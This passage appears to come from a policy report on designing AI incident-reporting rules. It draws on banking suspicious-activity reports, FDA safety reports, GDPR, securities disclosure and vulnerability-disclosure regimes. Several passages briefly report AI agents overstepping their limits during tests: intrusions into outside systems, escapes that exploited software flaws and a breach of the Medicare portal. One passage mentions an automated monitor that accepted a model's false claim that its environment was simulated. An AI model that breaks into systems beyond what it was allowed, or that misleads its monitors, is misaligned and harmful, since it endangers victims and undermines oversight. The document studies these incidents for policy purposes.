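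Another answer concerned repeat reports. In October 2000 a FinCEN newsletter suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and this helped to generate repeat filings for 25 years. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* reports FinCEN's new answer that no rule requires a bank to review a customer after filing a SAR to see whether the activity has continued.

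In the press release that accompanied the answers (FinCEN, 2025), a Treasury official said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity". The answers did not change the law, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* (2025). They came out just after the 2025 fiscal year ended, so the figure of 4.8 million SARs cannot show whether they worked.

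In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. Banks would direct more attention to high-risk customers and less to low-risk ones. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). That matters because examiners who treat every missed report as a failure push banks to file more. The proposal does not change the SAR requirements themselves. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists changes to those requirements among the reforms still to come.

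### Why a bigger fine can make reports useless

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models why banks report too much. A bank can pay to examine a transfer and receive a signal, which is either high (it looks like laundering) or low (it looks innocent). The signal is usually right. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer, and the government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether there is a report. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank, but there is no penalty for reporting an innocent transfer.

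Write α for the share of transfers that are laundering and δ for the probability that the signal is right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a transfer is laundering is

- αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)] after a high signal, and
- α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ] after a low one.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The bank sees a high signal on 180 transfers, of which 90 are laundering, and a low signal on 820, of which 10 are laundering. The chance of laundering is therefore one in two after a high signal and one in 82 after a low signal.

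If the bank reports only the 180, the government can concentrate on those transfers. With suitable values for its costs and benefits, its best choice in the model is to resolve 82% of the reported transfers and 2% of the rest. It then resolves 164 transfers in all and catches 74 of the 100 launderers. If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, a report no longer distinguishes one transfer from another. The government's best choice is then to resolve 16.4% of them, again 164, but it catches only 16 launderers and does only as well as it would if the bank reported nothing.

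The size of the fine determines which of these happens. Suppose filing a report costs the bank $50 and examining a transfer costs $9. After a low signal, the bank is fined for staying silent only if the transfer is laundering (one chance in 82) and the government finds out (one in 50). The expected penalty is the fine divided by 4,100, so the bank stays silent if the fine is at most $205,000. With a larger fine, reporting everything is cheaper.

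The fine also has to be large enough to make examining transfers worthwhile for the bank. Examining a transfer and reporting the high signals costs $18 per transfer on average and protects the bank from a fine in 0.18% of cases, so the fine must be at least $10,000.

| Fine for missing a launderer | What the bank does | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $1,200 | Examines nothing and reports nothing | 16 |
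| $10,000 to $205,000 | Reports the 180 transfers that look suspicious | 74 |
| Above $205,000 | Reports all 1,000 transfers | 16 |

Between about $1,200 and $10,000, the model has no stable outcome. If the bank reports nothing, the government investigates widely enough to make examining transfers worthwhile for the bank. If the bank reports well, the government nearly stops checking unreported transfers, and the bank can then save money by not examining transfers.

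A very large fine is worse than no fine in this model. The government catches the same 16 launderers either way, but under the large fine the bank also spends $59 per transfer on reports that give the government no information.

### Takáts's remedies

The obvious remedy is a smaller fine, but legislators could also charge a fee for each report. If they insisted on a fine of $410,000, a $50 fee would raise the bank's cost of filing to $100, and the bank would again do better not to report after a low signal. Takáts reasons that each report reduces the value of all the others, and that a fee would make banks take this loss into account. The fee would still work if the government returned the money to the industry as a whole. He also suggests a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record.

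Counterintuitively, Takáts finds that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes more intensively, so it is more likely to discover a bank that failed to report, and the same fine becomes a stronger threat. In the example, if the government put a fifth more effort into investigating, the highest fine compatible with selective reporting would drop from $205,000 to about $171,000. Legislators tend to raise fines after a disaster, and Takáts thinks they made this mistake with the Patriot Act of 2001.

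Applied to AI, the model implies that a vague, low threshold should not be combined with a heavy penalty for failing to report. The Moran bill comes close to this combination, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of delay in reporting near misses that developers have to judge for themselves. The model also implies a problem for supporters of early reporting, who want the first notice to be short and easy to file, because the easier a report is to file, the smaller the fine that will lead a company to report everything.

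A duty to follow up would partly address this problem. If every 24-hour notice commits the developer to finding the cause and writing it up within 60 days, each report creates more work for the developer. That work would discourage unnecessary reports, as Takáts's fee would, but it would also produce information.

### How well the model fits the evidence

Takáts found American data that matched his prediction. Courts' fines and restitution orders for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and FinCEN's fines for failing to file went from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year before the September 2001 attacks and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999, then declined.

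This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a few national totals over less than a decade. Prosecutors may have brought fewer laundering cases because they had other priorities after 2001. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his policies as suggestions for debate.

Better data from Italy suggest otherwise. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared how reporting changed at inspected and uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authority took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure from a regulator can therefore produce more good reports as well as more bad ones, at least at the levels Italian banks faced. This is consistent with the rising part of Takáts's curve, but it counts against assuming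 that every regime is already on the falling part.

The model's most important assumption is that a report conveys only that someone filed it. Takáts assumed this because a bank cannot fit everything it knows about a customer into a short form. But a real SAR includes names, amounts and a written explanation, and a report on an AI agent could include the commands the agent ran. If a recipient can tell a strong report from a weak one by reading the first paragraph, over-reporting does much less harm than it does in the model.

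Takáts also assumes that nobody can reconstruct afterwards what the bank knew. But a regulator could often use an AI developer's logs to reconstruct what the developer knew. It could then fine only developers that lacked good grounds for staying silent, which would remove much of the reason to report everything.

### Expedited reports in cancer trials

Drug regulators have measured the quality of the reports they receive, which FinCEN has not managed to do. A company testing a new drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an expedited report of any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused. It has 15 days, or 7 if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. Between 2006 and 2014, the FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 of these reports a year.

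The FDA had already tried to reduce the number of reports by narrowing the rule. Companies had tended to report a serious event whenever they could not rule out the drug as a cause. The new rule, published in September 2010 and effective from March 2011, required evidence that the drug was the cause. Advanced lung cancer can itself cause blood clots, so a single clot in a patient with the disease would not normally justify an expedited report.

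Jonathan Jarow, Sean Khozin and colleagues at the FDA then checked whether companies were following the rule. In a random sample of 160 expedited reports that the cancer office received in 2015, only 22 (14%) were informative. The rest were uninformative or did not meet the FDA's criteria for submission, according to RAPS's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative*. The number of reports per drug under study had, if anything, risen slightly since the rule was published.

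The sample was small enough that, by chance alone, the true share could have been anywhere from about 9% to 20%. It came from one office, whose patients are often so ill that serious events are common with or without the drug. FDA staff also decided what counted as informative. These limitations don't make it likely that most of the reports were useful.

The higher threshold did not reduce the number of reports. Researchers who looked into why found that most companies had not changed how they decided what to report. Filing a needless report annoys a reviewer, but failing to file a necessary one may conceal a danger to patients, and the new rule did not change that. Jarow complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*.

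The FDA later planned to have companies submit the reports digitally, which would make it easier to find real warning signs and pick out uninformative reports, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events*. *Reducing Uninformative IND Safety Reports* (2020) found that companies were still over-reporting significantly and offered a list of serious events to expect in lung cancer patients. With a list like this, a company can count blood clots and report if the drug group has too many, rather than judge whether a single clot means anything.

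A regulator for AI could publish similar lists once it had received enough reports. If nearly every test agent tries to access systems it finds blocked, developers could send a quarterly count of these attempts and save individual reports for agents that got past the block. In 2026 nobody yet knew which misbehaviour was common enough to go on such a list.

### Europe's 72-hour rule

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that discovers a breach of personal data must notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. An email sent to the wrong customer can therefore require a report. The organisation must tell the people whose data leaked only if the risk to them is high.

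The law firm DLA Piper counted more than 400 notifications a day across Europe in its January 2026 survey, or roughly 150,000 a year. An organisation that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fine is large and notifying takes little effort, Takáts would expect many trivial notices. Nobody can tell from the total how many were trivial or how many the authorities read closely.

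In November 2025 the European Commission proposed raising the threshold, so that organisations would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The 72-hour rule stays in force until the European Parliament and the member states agree to a change.

An extra day would let an organisation find out more before it reports, with little disadvantage to the authority. A higher threshold would stop the authority from seeing breaches that organisations judge to be moderate. Some of those judgements will be wrong. At present an authority can read the notice and disagree, but under the proposal it would usually not know that a judgement had been made.

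### Reading 100 reports out of 500

An example with invented numbers separates the effect of the threshold from the effect of sorting. In one year, AI developers notice 1,000 anomalies, of which 10 are grave. The office that receives their reports can read only 100 reports properly in that time.

| Arrangement | Reports filed | Grave cases among them | Grave cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, read at random | 500 | 9 | 1.8 |
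| High threshold | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Low threshold, with the same 50 read first | 500 | 9 | 6.3 |

With a low threshold and no sorting, the office reads a fifth of the reports and finds, on average, a fifth of the nine grave cases reported. With a high threshold, it has time to read everything and finds all six grave cases reported, but the other four never reach it. In the last arrangement, developers file all 500 reports, but the office first reads the 50 that a high threshold would have caught. It finds the same six cases, then uses its remaining time to read 50 of the other 450 reports. Those 450 contain three grave cases, so it finds another third of a case on average.

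Critics of low thresholds are right about the first row, where an office reads reports in the order they arrive. That office would do far better with a high threshold. California could face this problem if it lowered its threshold, because Cal OES must review every developer's report.

But this comparison assumes that the office works the same way under both thresholds, and it could change how it works. If it read reports at random, it would need to read at least 334 of the 500 to beat the high threshold. Alternatively, it could sort the reports well enough to get seven of the nine grave cases into the first hundred, which would be a modest achievement.

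The gain in the last row is small because the office's test is no better than the one the high threshold would have applied. The low threshold has another advantage that the table doesn't show. The 400 unread reports stay on file, so if an agent later breaks into a hospital, an investigator can search them for earlier signs of the same fault. Banks' reports are mostly useful for this kind of search.

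Somebody still has to decide which 50 reports come first. The developer knows most about the event, so the form could include a box for it to mark a case as urgent. But the FDA's expedited channel was also meant for urgent reports, and companies filled it with uninformative ones. If a regulator punishes developers for leaving the box blank, they will tick it every time, and Takáts's problem will recur among the reports marked urgent.

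The office would do better to sort reports by facts that the developer cannot easily exaggerate or play down, such as whether the agent reached a system outside the company, whether it used a password that nobody had given it, and whether someone had switched off a required control. The office could read every report in which at least two of these things happened, and a random sample of the rest. AI models could help with the first pass, as Claude did when it reviewed 9.2 million of Anthropic's flagged transcripts. However, an automated monitor has already accepted a model's mistaken claim that its surroundings were simulated.

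### A handful of developers and no known base rate

An AI regime would receive reports from far fewer organisations than the older regimes do. About 335,000 businesses and other filers send reports to FinCEN, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. An office that gets most of its reports from five or ten companies can get to know them. If one company files 400 of the 500 reports, an official can call and ask why. The official can also tell every company which of its reports were useful, which FinCEN can't do for banks.

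Even a few developers could file many reports, because one fault in a test environment can affect thousands of runs in a night. A rule that counted each agent's conduct separately could have required about 700 reports on the Hugging Face attack, when one would have been enough. Developers should therefore file one report for each cause, or for each group of related events, and include the number of runs involved. Under this rule, Anthropic's four intrusions, which took place in seven test runs, would have led to four reports.

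Developers also have different incentives from banks. A bank loses almost nothing by filing a needless report about a customer, whereas a developer reports on its own product and may lose business or be sued. In Takáts's model, a higher cost of reporting raises both the fine needed to get any reports and the fine that would make a company report everything. Silence is therefore a greater danger with AI than in banking, as when OpenAI decided not to disclose the German wiki activity. But the drug companies over-report on their own products, so this argument shouldn't be given too much weight.

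The other large difference is that nobody knows how common grave cases are. The example used a rate of 10 in 1,000, but no public evidence supports that figure or any other. Anthropic found four serious intrusions in 481 million transcripts, but most of the transcripts came from work in which an intrusion was unlikely, and no other developer has published a comparable search. The row of the table in which readers find the largest share of grave cases is the same whatever the base rate, but the base rate affects how many readers are worth paying for and whether a year with few reports means that the models behaved well or that the threshold was too high.

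With a high threshold, the office can't answer that last question, because nobody reported the cases it would need to count. Randomly checking reports under a low threshold would provide an answer, but slowly. In the example, the office reads 50 randomly chosen reports a year from the 450 it ranks lowest and finds about one grave case every three years. At that rate, it would need most of a decade to estimate with any confidence how many grave cases its sorting misses. Because models change every few months, the office would do better to read a much larger sample in the first year or two and then set the threshold based on what it finds.

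## Does prior consultation prevent harm or cause delay?

Sorting reports well helps an agency find the serious ones, but it doesn't determine whether anyone else should wait while the agency reads them. Older rules in banking, securities and software security have made people wait in different ways. Consultation prevented harm when the agency used the time for something specific, such as freezing money or preparing a software fix. It mostly caused delay when the agency had no use for most of the requests or no deadline for answering them.

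### Asking permission to move money in Britain

A British bank that suspects a customer's money comes from crime could be guilty of money laundering under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 if it moves the money, even after reporting its suspicion. To avoid this, it can ask the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering" before it completes the transaction. If the agency consents, the bank has a defence to the main laundering offences, but consent does not mean that the money is legitimate.

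Suppose a customer asks the bank on Monday 2 March 2026 to send £40,000 to a car dealer, and the bank contacts the agency that day. The agency has seven working days to refuse, counted from the next day, so its deadline is Wednesday 11 March. If it consents or doesn't reply by then, the bank may pay. If it refuses on 11 March, a 31-day moratorium begins, and the bank must hold the money until 10 April while police investigate or ask a court to freeze it. A judge can extend the moratorium by 31 days at a time, up to 186 extra days, so the wait could last until 13 October at the latest.

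Meanwhile the bank usually can't explain the delay. Staff who reveal that they have made a report commit the offence of tipping off if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. Innocent customers can suffer as a result. HSBC held up four transfers by a customer, Jayesh Shah, in 2006 and 2007, and he claimed that the unexplained delays had cost him more than $300 million. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2012. Prosecutions for tipping off are uncommon, and *POCA Advisory Issue 3* (Clare and Clifford, 2026) describes a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2026 as a rare example.

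### What the British requests achieve

The table gives the number of requests in each year to the end of March. An empty cell means the figure is unknown.

| Year to March | Requests | Refused | Money denied to suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 22,691 | | |
| 2021 | About 105,000 | | |
| 2022 | About 83,000 | Just over 2,000 (2%) | |
| 2023 | 74,431 | 1,995 (3%) | £272.7 million |
| 2024 | 57,081 | 2,881 (5%) | £240.1 million |
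| 2025 | 57,666 | | £382.6 million |

The system catches crime that the police would otherwise have missed. According to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* (2024), 1,804 of the requests the agency initially refused in the year to March 2024 concerned matters that no known investigation had covered. The authorities later restrained, froze or confiscated a total of £121 million in 976 of those cases. The banks had given the police new information and held the money long enough for them to act on it.

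The sums frozen are sometimes small. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Booklet March 2026* (2026) describes a case in which two groups stole more than £300,000 by disguising transfers as charity spending. The agency's refusal allowed police to freeze just over £10,000. The intelligence was more useful than the freeze, since members of the groups were later convicted.

However, about 95% of requests in the year to March 2024 were not refused. The average decision took 3.11 days, so banks and their customers waited roughly 177,500 days in total. There were 1,797 cases of immediate action against the money, or one for every 99 days of waiting. Many of the waits probably did the customer little harm, but most were of no use to the agency.

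Refusals are also often temporary. The agency later granted 906 of the requests it had refused that year, up from 72 the year before, mainly because police made more use of the moratorium to investigate. Using the moratorium this way is reasonable if it helps police avoid freezing an innocent person's money, but that person still has to wait.

### The Law Commission and the higher thresholds

The volume of requests was a problem well before it peaked in 2021. 6KBW's *Suspicious activity reports the Law Commission report* describes an office with 25 staff that received about 100 requests each working day. The National Crime Agency called the system untenable in that form.

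In 2019 the Law Commission, a public body that recommends legal reforms, published a review of the system based partly on a sample of hundreds of reports. It found that the agency received far more reports than originally expected and that many were of limited use. British reporting thresholds were lower than those of most countries, according to the Law Society's *Law Commission review of the suspicious activity report regime*. The commission made 19 recommendations, including better guidance, but advised keeping the procedure for seeking consent. Debevoise predicted in *UK Law Commission recommends reforms to money* (2019) that the changes would have limited practical effect. The Home Office published its *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* in 2024, almost five years after the review.

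Ministers had more success with a simpler change. In January 2023 they raised from £250 to £1,000 the amount below which a bank may operate an account without asking for consent. Requests fell by 23% in the year to March 2024, while refusals rose by 44%, which suggests that banks were sending fewer pointless requests. The higher threshold was probably not the only cause, because requests had already fallen by about a fifth in the year to March 2022.

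The money denied to suspects also fell by £32.6 million, but the £1,000 threshold is unlikely to explain this. Refused cases worth between £5 million and £10 million accounted for a drop of nearly £47 million, and the threshold would not have removed cases that large. The following year, the sum denied rose to a record £382.6 million on almost the same number of requests, according to the IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). One request accounted for about 27% of that sum, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, but the remaining £279 million was still more than the year before. Decisions also became slightly faster, averaging 2.8 days.

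The government raised the threshold again, to £3,000, on 31 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025). This was too late to affect the figures in the table.

For AI, the British figures suggest setting a higher threshold for consultation than for reporting, because developers who must consult first have to wait for a reply. Those who are free to carry on after reporting aren't delayed if nobody reads the report.

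The comparison with British banks fails in one important respect, because an AI developer that consults an agency before telling anyone else keeps the victim uninformed, not the suspect. Banks keep a report secret because a money launderer who learns of it may move the money, which stays where it is while the bank waits. A hospital that learns of an intrusion can change its passwords, but until then the ones an AI agent has stolen continue to work.

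### Delaying publication under American securities law

American securities law requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It may disclose later only if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in writing.

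The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 days, and then by a further 60 in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. Any longer delay requires an order from the SEC.

A company sends its request to the FBI, either directly or through another agency. It describes the attack, the systems affected and the progress of repairs, and states exactly when it decided the incident was material. The FBI turns down companies that don't ask immediately after that decision. It checks the facts with other agencies and refers the case to the Justice Department, which makes the finding.

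Asking for a delay does not extend the deadline, so the company must publish if the department hasn't granted one by the fourth business day. SEC staff have confirmed that consulting the department does not by itself make an incident material. A similar assurance could help developers that worry about triggering a formal duty by calling an agency.

The test in the Justice Department's guidelines of December 2023 is whether publication would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. A devastating attack through a well-known flaw may not qualify, because attackers would learn nothing from its publication. A smaller attack through a flaw with no known fix might qualify, as might a case in which publication would alert a suspect whom the police were about to arrest.

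### AT&T and F5

AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The thieves took records of calls and texts by nearly all of its mobile customers over about six months of 2022, but not the content of the calls and texts. The Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure on 9 May and another on 5 June. AT&T disclosed the breach on 12 July, 84 days after it heard of the claim, and reported that police had arrested at least one person.

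Twenty of the 84 days passed before the first approval, so government consultation does not account for the whole delay. The FBI said the time had helped both its investigation and AT&T's response, but it gave no detailed reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether a shorter delay would have been enough. Customers learned of the theft when investors did, and people whom exposed call records could endanger, such as journalists' sources, had no warning for almost three months.

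F5, which makes equipment that manages and protects network traffic, offers a better example of a useful delay. It learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a state had entered its systems, where they stole source code and information about flaws it had not yet fixed. The Justice Department approved a delay on 12 September. F5 disclosed the breach and released software updates on 15 October, and CISA ordered federal agencies to install them. An announcement in August would have drawn other attackers' attention to F5's products before customers had updates to install.

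Approved delays appear to be rare. AT&T and F5 are the best-known companies to receive one, and company filings don't show how many requests the department refused. Approvals may be rare because the rule requires officials to justify each delay, though some companies may not ask because they have only four business days.

Banking trade groups asked the SEC in May 2025 to abolish the publication rule, arguing that the delay procedure was too narrow and complicated. They also pointed out that criminals use the rule for extortion. In 2023 one gang complained to the SEC that its victim had failed to disclose the attack. The rule was still in force in September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella described it.

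A different American rule made delay automatic. From 2007, telephone companies that discovered a breach of customers' records had to notify the Secret Service and the FBI, then wait seven business days before telling customers, unless the customers needed an urgent warning. In December 2023 the Federal Communications Commission voted to end the compulsory wait and let law enforcement ask for a delay when it needed one. The commission had concluded that the few cases in which secrecy helped did not justify making customers wait in every case.

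The securities rule was written for investors, so it is an imperfect model for AI. An agent's escape may matter greatly to public safety without affecting a share price. The procedure was also designed for companies attacked by someone else. An AI developer asking for secrecy would often be asking to hide its own failure, so officials would have more reason to be sceptical.

### Fixed deadlines for software flaws

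In software security, researchers who report a flaw privately usually give the software's maker a deadline before they publish. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers exchange such reports, normally allows 45 days, whether or not a fix is ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days for a fix and usually publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days for a fix.

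The deadline gives software makers a reason to hurry. Project Zero reported that makers had repaired 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them under the 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. Their average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. Makers may have become faster for other reasons, so these figures do not prove that the deadline caused the improvement.

Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) tested this more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* by comparing how quickly companies repaired flaws before and after the flaws became public. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a repair was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. If a company had a 1% chance of releasing a repair each day while a flaw was secret, publication would raise this to almost 2.5% and cut the expected wait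 from 100 days to about 40.

Faster repairs do not always reduce attacks. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) studied attacks on decoy computers. When a company released a repair for a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped, probably because attackers could study the repair to find the flaw, and then gradually declined. Repairing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks at first. Publication can therefore endanger users who are slow to install a repair, even when the maker has done everything right.

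*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses a model to explain why keeping a flaw secret for a limited period can be better than publishing it immediately or never. The software maker pays for a quick repair but bears only part of its users' losses, so it tends to work more slowly than is best overall. A coordinator can speed up the repair by shortening the period of secrecy. If users can protect themselves without a repair, for example by switching off a feature, the best period of secrecy is shorter.

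Both empirical studies use data from the early 2000s, and attackers have since become faster, so their exact figures may no longer hold. The incentive they describe is more likely to have lasted.

Project Zero has also tried announcing flaws without their technical details. Under a trial that began in July 2025, it names the affected company and product and gives the date the deadline expires, all within about a week of reporting the flaw. This tells users that a repair is coming but gives attackers little help.

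AI incidents differ from software flaws in who controls the deadline for disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's program can publish it if the maker does nothing, which puts pressure on the maker to act. A developer that discovers a break-in by its own agent faces no such pressure unless the victim or an outside group has discovered it too. The developer may also be unable to fix the problem as it would a software flaw, because changing a model's behaviour can require new training with uncertain results. A rule that allowed secrecy until the problem was fixed could therefore let the developer conceal the incident for as long as the model was in use.

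### China's duty to tell the state within 48 hours

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. They must also repair it and, if affected users need to act, tell them. Researchers may not publish the details before a repair exists unless the company and the authorities agree that early publication is necessary. They also may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

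The rules could help defenders if the ministry used the reports only to warn them. But *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) found that the ministry shares reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts hacking operations abroad. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers had been using more previously unknown flaws, and thought the reporting rule had probably contributed. Neither finding shows that a particular report led to an attack, but both give good reason to worry about who receives reports.

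There is earlier evidence of the same conflict of interest. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart, but was much slower with some that hackers were likely to exploit. The company later reported that the database's operators had changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries, which made the delays harder to see.

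The rules have also discouraged researchers from reporting flaws to the people best placed to fix them. In November 2021 an employee of Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program used in a huge number of computer systems, and followed normal international practice by reporting it to the volunteers who maintained the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

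An American security agency would be subject to different laws and more public scrutiny, so China's experience does not predict how it would behave. But the NSA, too, both defends computer systems and breaks into them to gather intelligence. A report on an AI agent that found a new way into foreign systems would interest both sides of the agency. This is a reason for any consultation rule to limit how the agency can use reports, instead of relying on the agency to use them only for defence.

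### Europe's reporting duty and the fear of a stockpile

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The manufacturer must send a final report within 14 days of a repair or other protective measure becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

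In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter opposing an earlier draft. They warned that dozens of government bodies would have access to a continually updated collection of unfixed flaws, which hackers could steal and governments could use for spying. They wanted to ban offensive use of the flaws and require reporting only after a fix was available.

The final law still requires a report within 24 hours, but it lets the national team delay passing sensitive details to other countries when there are good security reasons. The duty also covers only flaws that an attacker has already used. This reduces the added danger, but a leak could still give one group's secret method to many others. The duty is too new for anyone to know whether the warning was justified.

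Europe's rule requires a manufacturer to report a flaw but does not require it to wait for an answer. Once the manufacturer knows of the flaw, it must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. This is a useful precedent for telling an agency and victims at the same time.

The law's reporting duty would not clearly cover escaped agents. The law defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. An AI agent that breaks into a system without instructions may have no malicious person behind it. If OpenAI's agents had escaped in October 2026 instead of July, the maker of the software they exploited could have argued that it did not have to report the flaw.

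### How long a wait is worth it

An invented example shows how to weigh misuse against delay. Suppose that publishing an incident immediately would lead to misuse causing 20 units of harm, all of which consultation would prevent. Each day of consultation causes 4 units of harm to uninformed people, because they don't know to change their passwords or search their logs. The net benefit of *d* days of consultation is 20 − 4*d*, so consultation prevents more harm than it causes only if it takes less than 5 days.

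Five days is the break-even point, but the best wait is usually shorter, because the agency may identify the dangerous details in the first hours and contribute less on later days. In this version, it still prevents 20 units of misuse over five days, but most of that comes from its early work.

| Day | Misuse prevented by that day's work | Loss to uninformed people | Total net benefit so far |
|---|---|---|---|
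| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The agency should stop after two days, when the next day's work would prevent only 3 units of misuse at a cost of 4.

Most incidents may also be safe to publish. Suppose only one in ten is dangerous, and the developer has to consult about all ten because it can't tell which one it is. If victims bear 3 of the 4 units of daily loss, the result depends on how the consultation works.

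| Arrangement for ten incidents | Misuse prevented | Loss from waiting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wait five days, and nobody else knows | 20 | 200 | −180 |
| The agency clears nine in half a day and holds the dangerous one for two days | 15 | 26 | −11 |
| The same, but the developer tells victims immediately | 15 | 6.5 | +8.5 |

With these numbers, a quick agency greatly reduces the loss, but consultation is worthwhile only if victims don't have to wait. The conclusion would change if publication could cause 2,000 units of misuse, as it might for a method of shutting down power stations. Nobody has measured either quantity for AI incidents, so the calculation cannot justify a particular deadline. Anyone proposing a delay would still need to estimate what it would prevent and who would be harmed by it.

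### Designing a wait that ends

The older regimes differ most in what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Regime | Longest wait | If the authority doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| British money-laundering consent | Seven working days, then 31 days after a refusal and up to 186 more with a court's approval | The bank may proceed |
| American securities disclosure | Up to 120 days, or longer with an SEC order | The company must publish |
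| Voluntary software disclosure | Commonly 45 or 90 days | The finder may publish |
| China's vulnerability rules | Until a repair, with no fixed limit | The details stay unpublished |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No required wait | The manufacturer must still inform users |

The American and British rules both support letting an AI developer publish if officials don't object in time. Britain has kept most waits short this way despite receiving tens of thousands of requests a year. Under China's approach, a busy or reluctant agency can prolong secrecy by doing nothing.

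Officials who want more time should have to identify the harm that publication would cause and the work they will do to prevent it. On the public evidence, F5's delay met that test, because customers had a fix by the end of the delay. AT&T's delay may have met it too, but outsiders cannot check because the reasons were not published.

Britain's higher thresholds also suggest that a rule can limit consultation to incidents that look dangerous to publish, because an agency can stop receiving many minor requests and lose little of use.

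Whoever receives the request should also have nothing to gain from leaving a flaw unfixed. If a government gives this job to an intelligence agency, it could let a separate defensive agency end the delay.

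## Does legal protection produce more candid reports?

Rules on timing depend on the developer writing an honest report. It may not want to, because the report that would help others most can also expose it to fines and lawsuits. Other industries have responded by limiting how anyone may use a report. In aviation, these limits seem to have led to many more reports, but there is much less evidence that they prevent accidents.

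### What a candid report gives away

Suppose an agent under test gets into a shop's customer database on 9 May because a network filter was off. The developer could explain the cause in either of two ways:

- "A configuration issue allowed unintended network access during an evaluation."
- "Two engineers told their manager on 4 May that the filter was off. She left it off until the test ended on 11 May, because a restart would have cost a week."

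Both accounts are true. Another developer could learn from the second that its own managers might put a schedule ahead of a safeguard, but the shop's lawyers could also learn from it that the company knew about the fault five days before the break-in. The first account would be of little use to the lawyers in court or to other developers.

The federal practices of October 2026 increase this exposure because a company that follows them well collects the best evidence against itself in one file. As Hoefer describes them, the practices call for a developer to reconstruct what its agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report.

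A developer deciding how frank to be with officials also has to allow for the chance that its words will become public. In November 2026, after a senator asked for them, an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach of the Medicare portal. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, at least 29 days after it knew. The email, which OpenAI sent to an address for security tips from the public, later reached ABC News.

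### The economics of owning up

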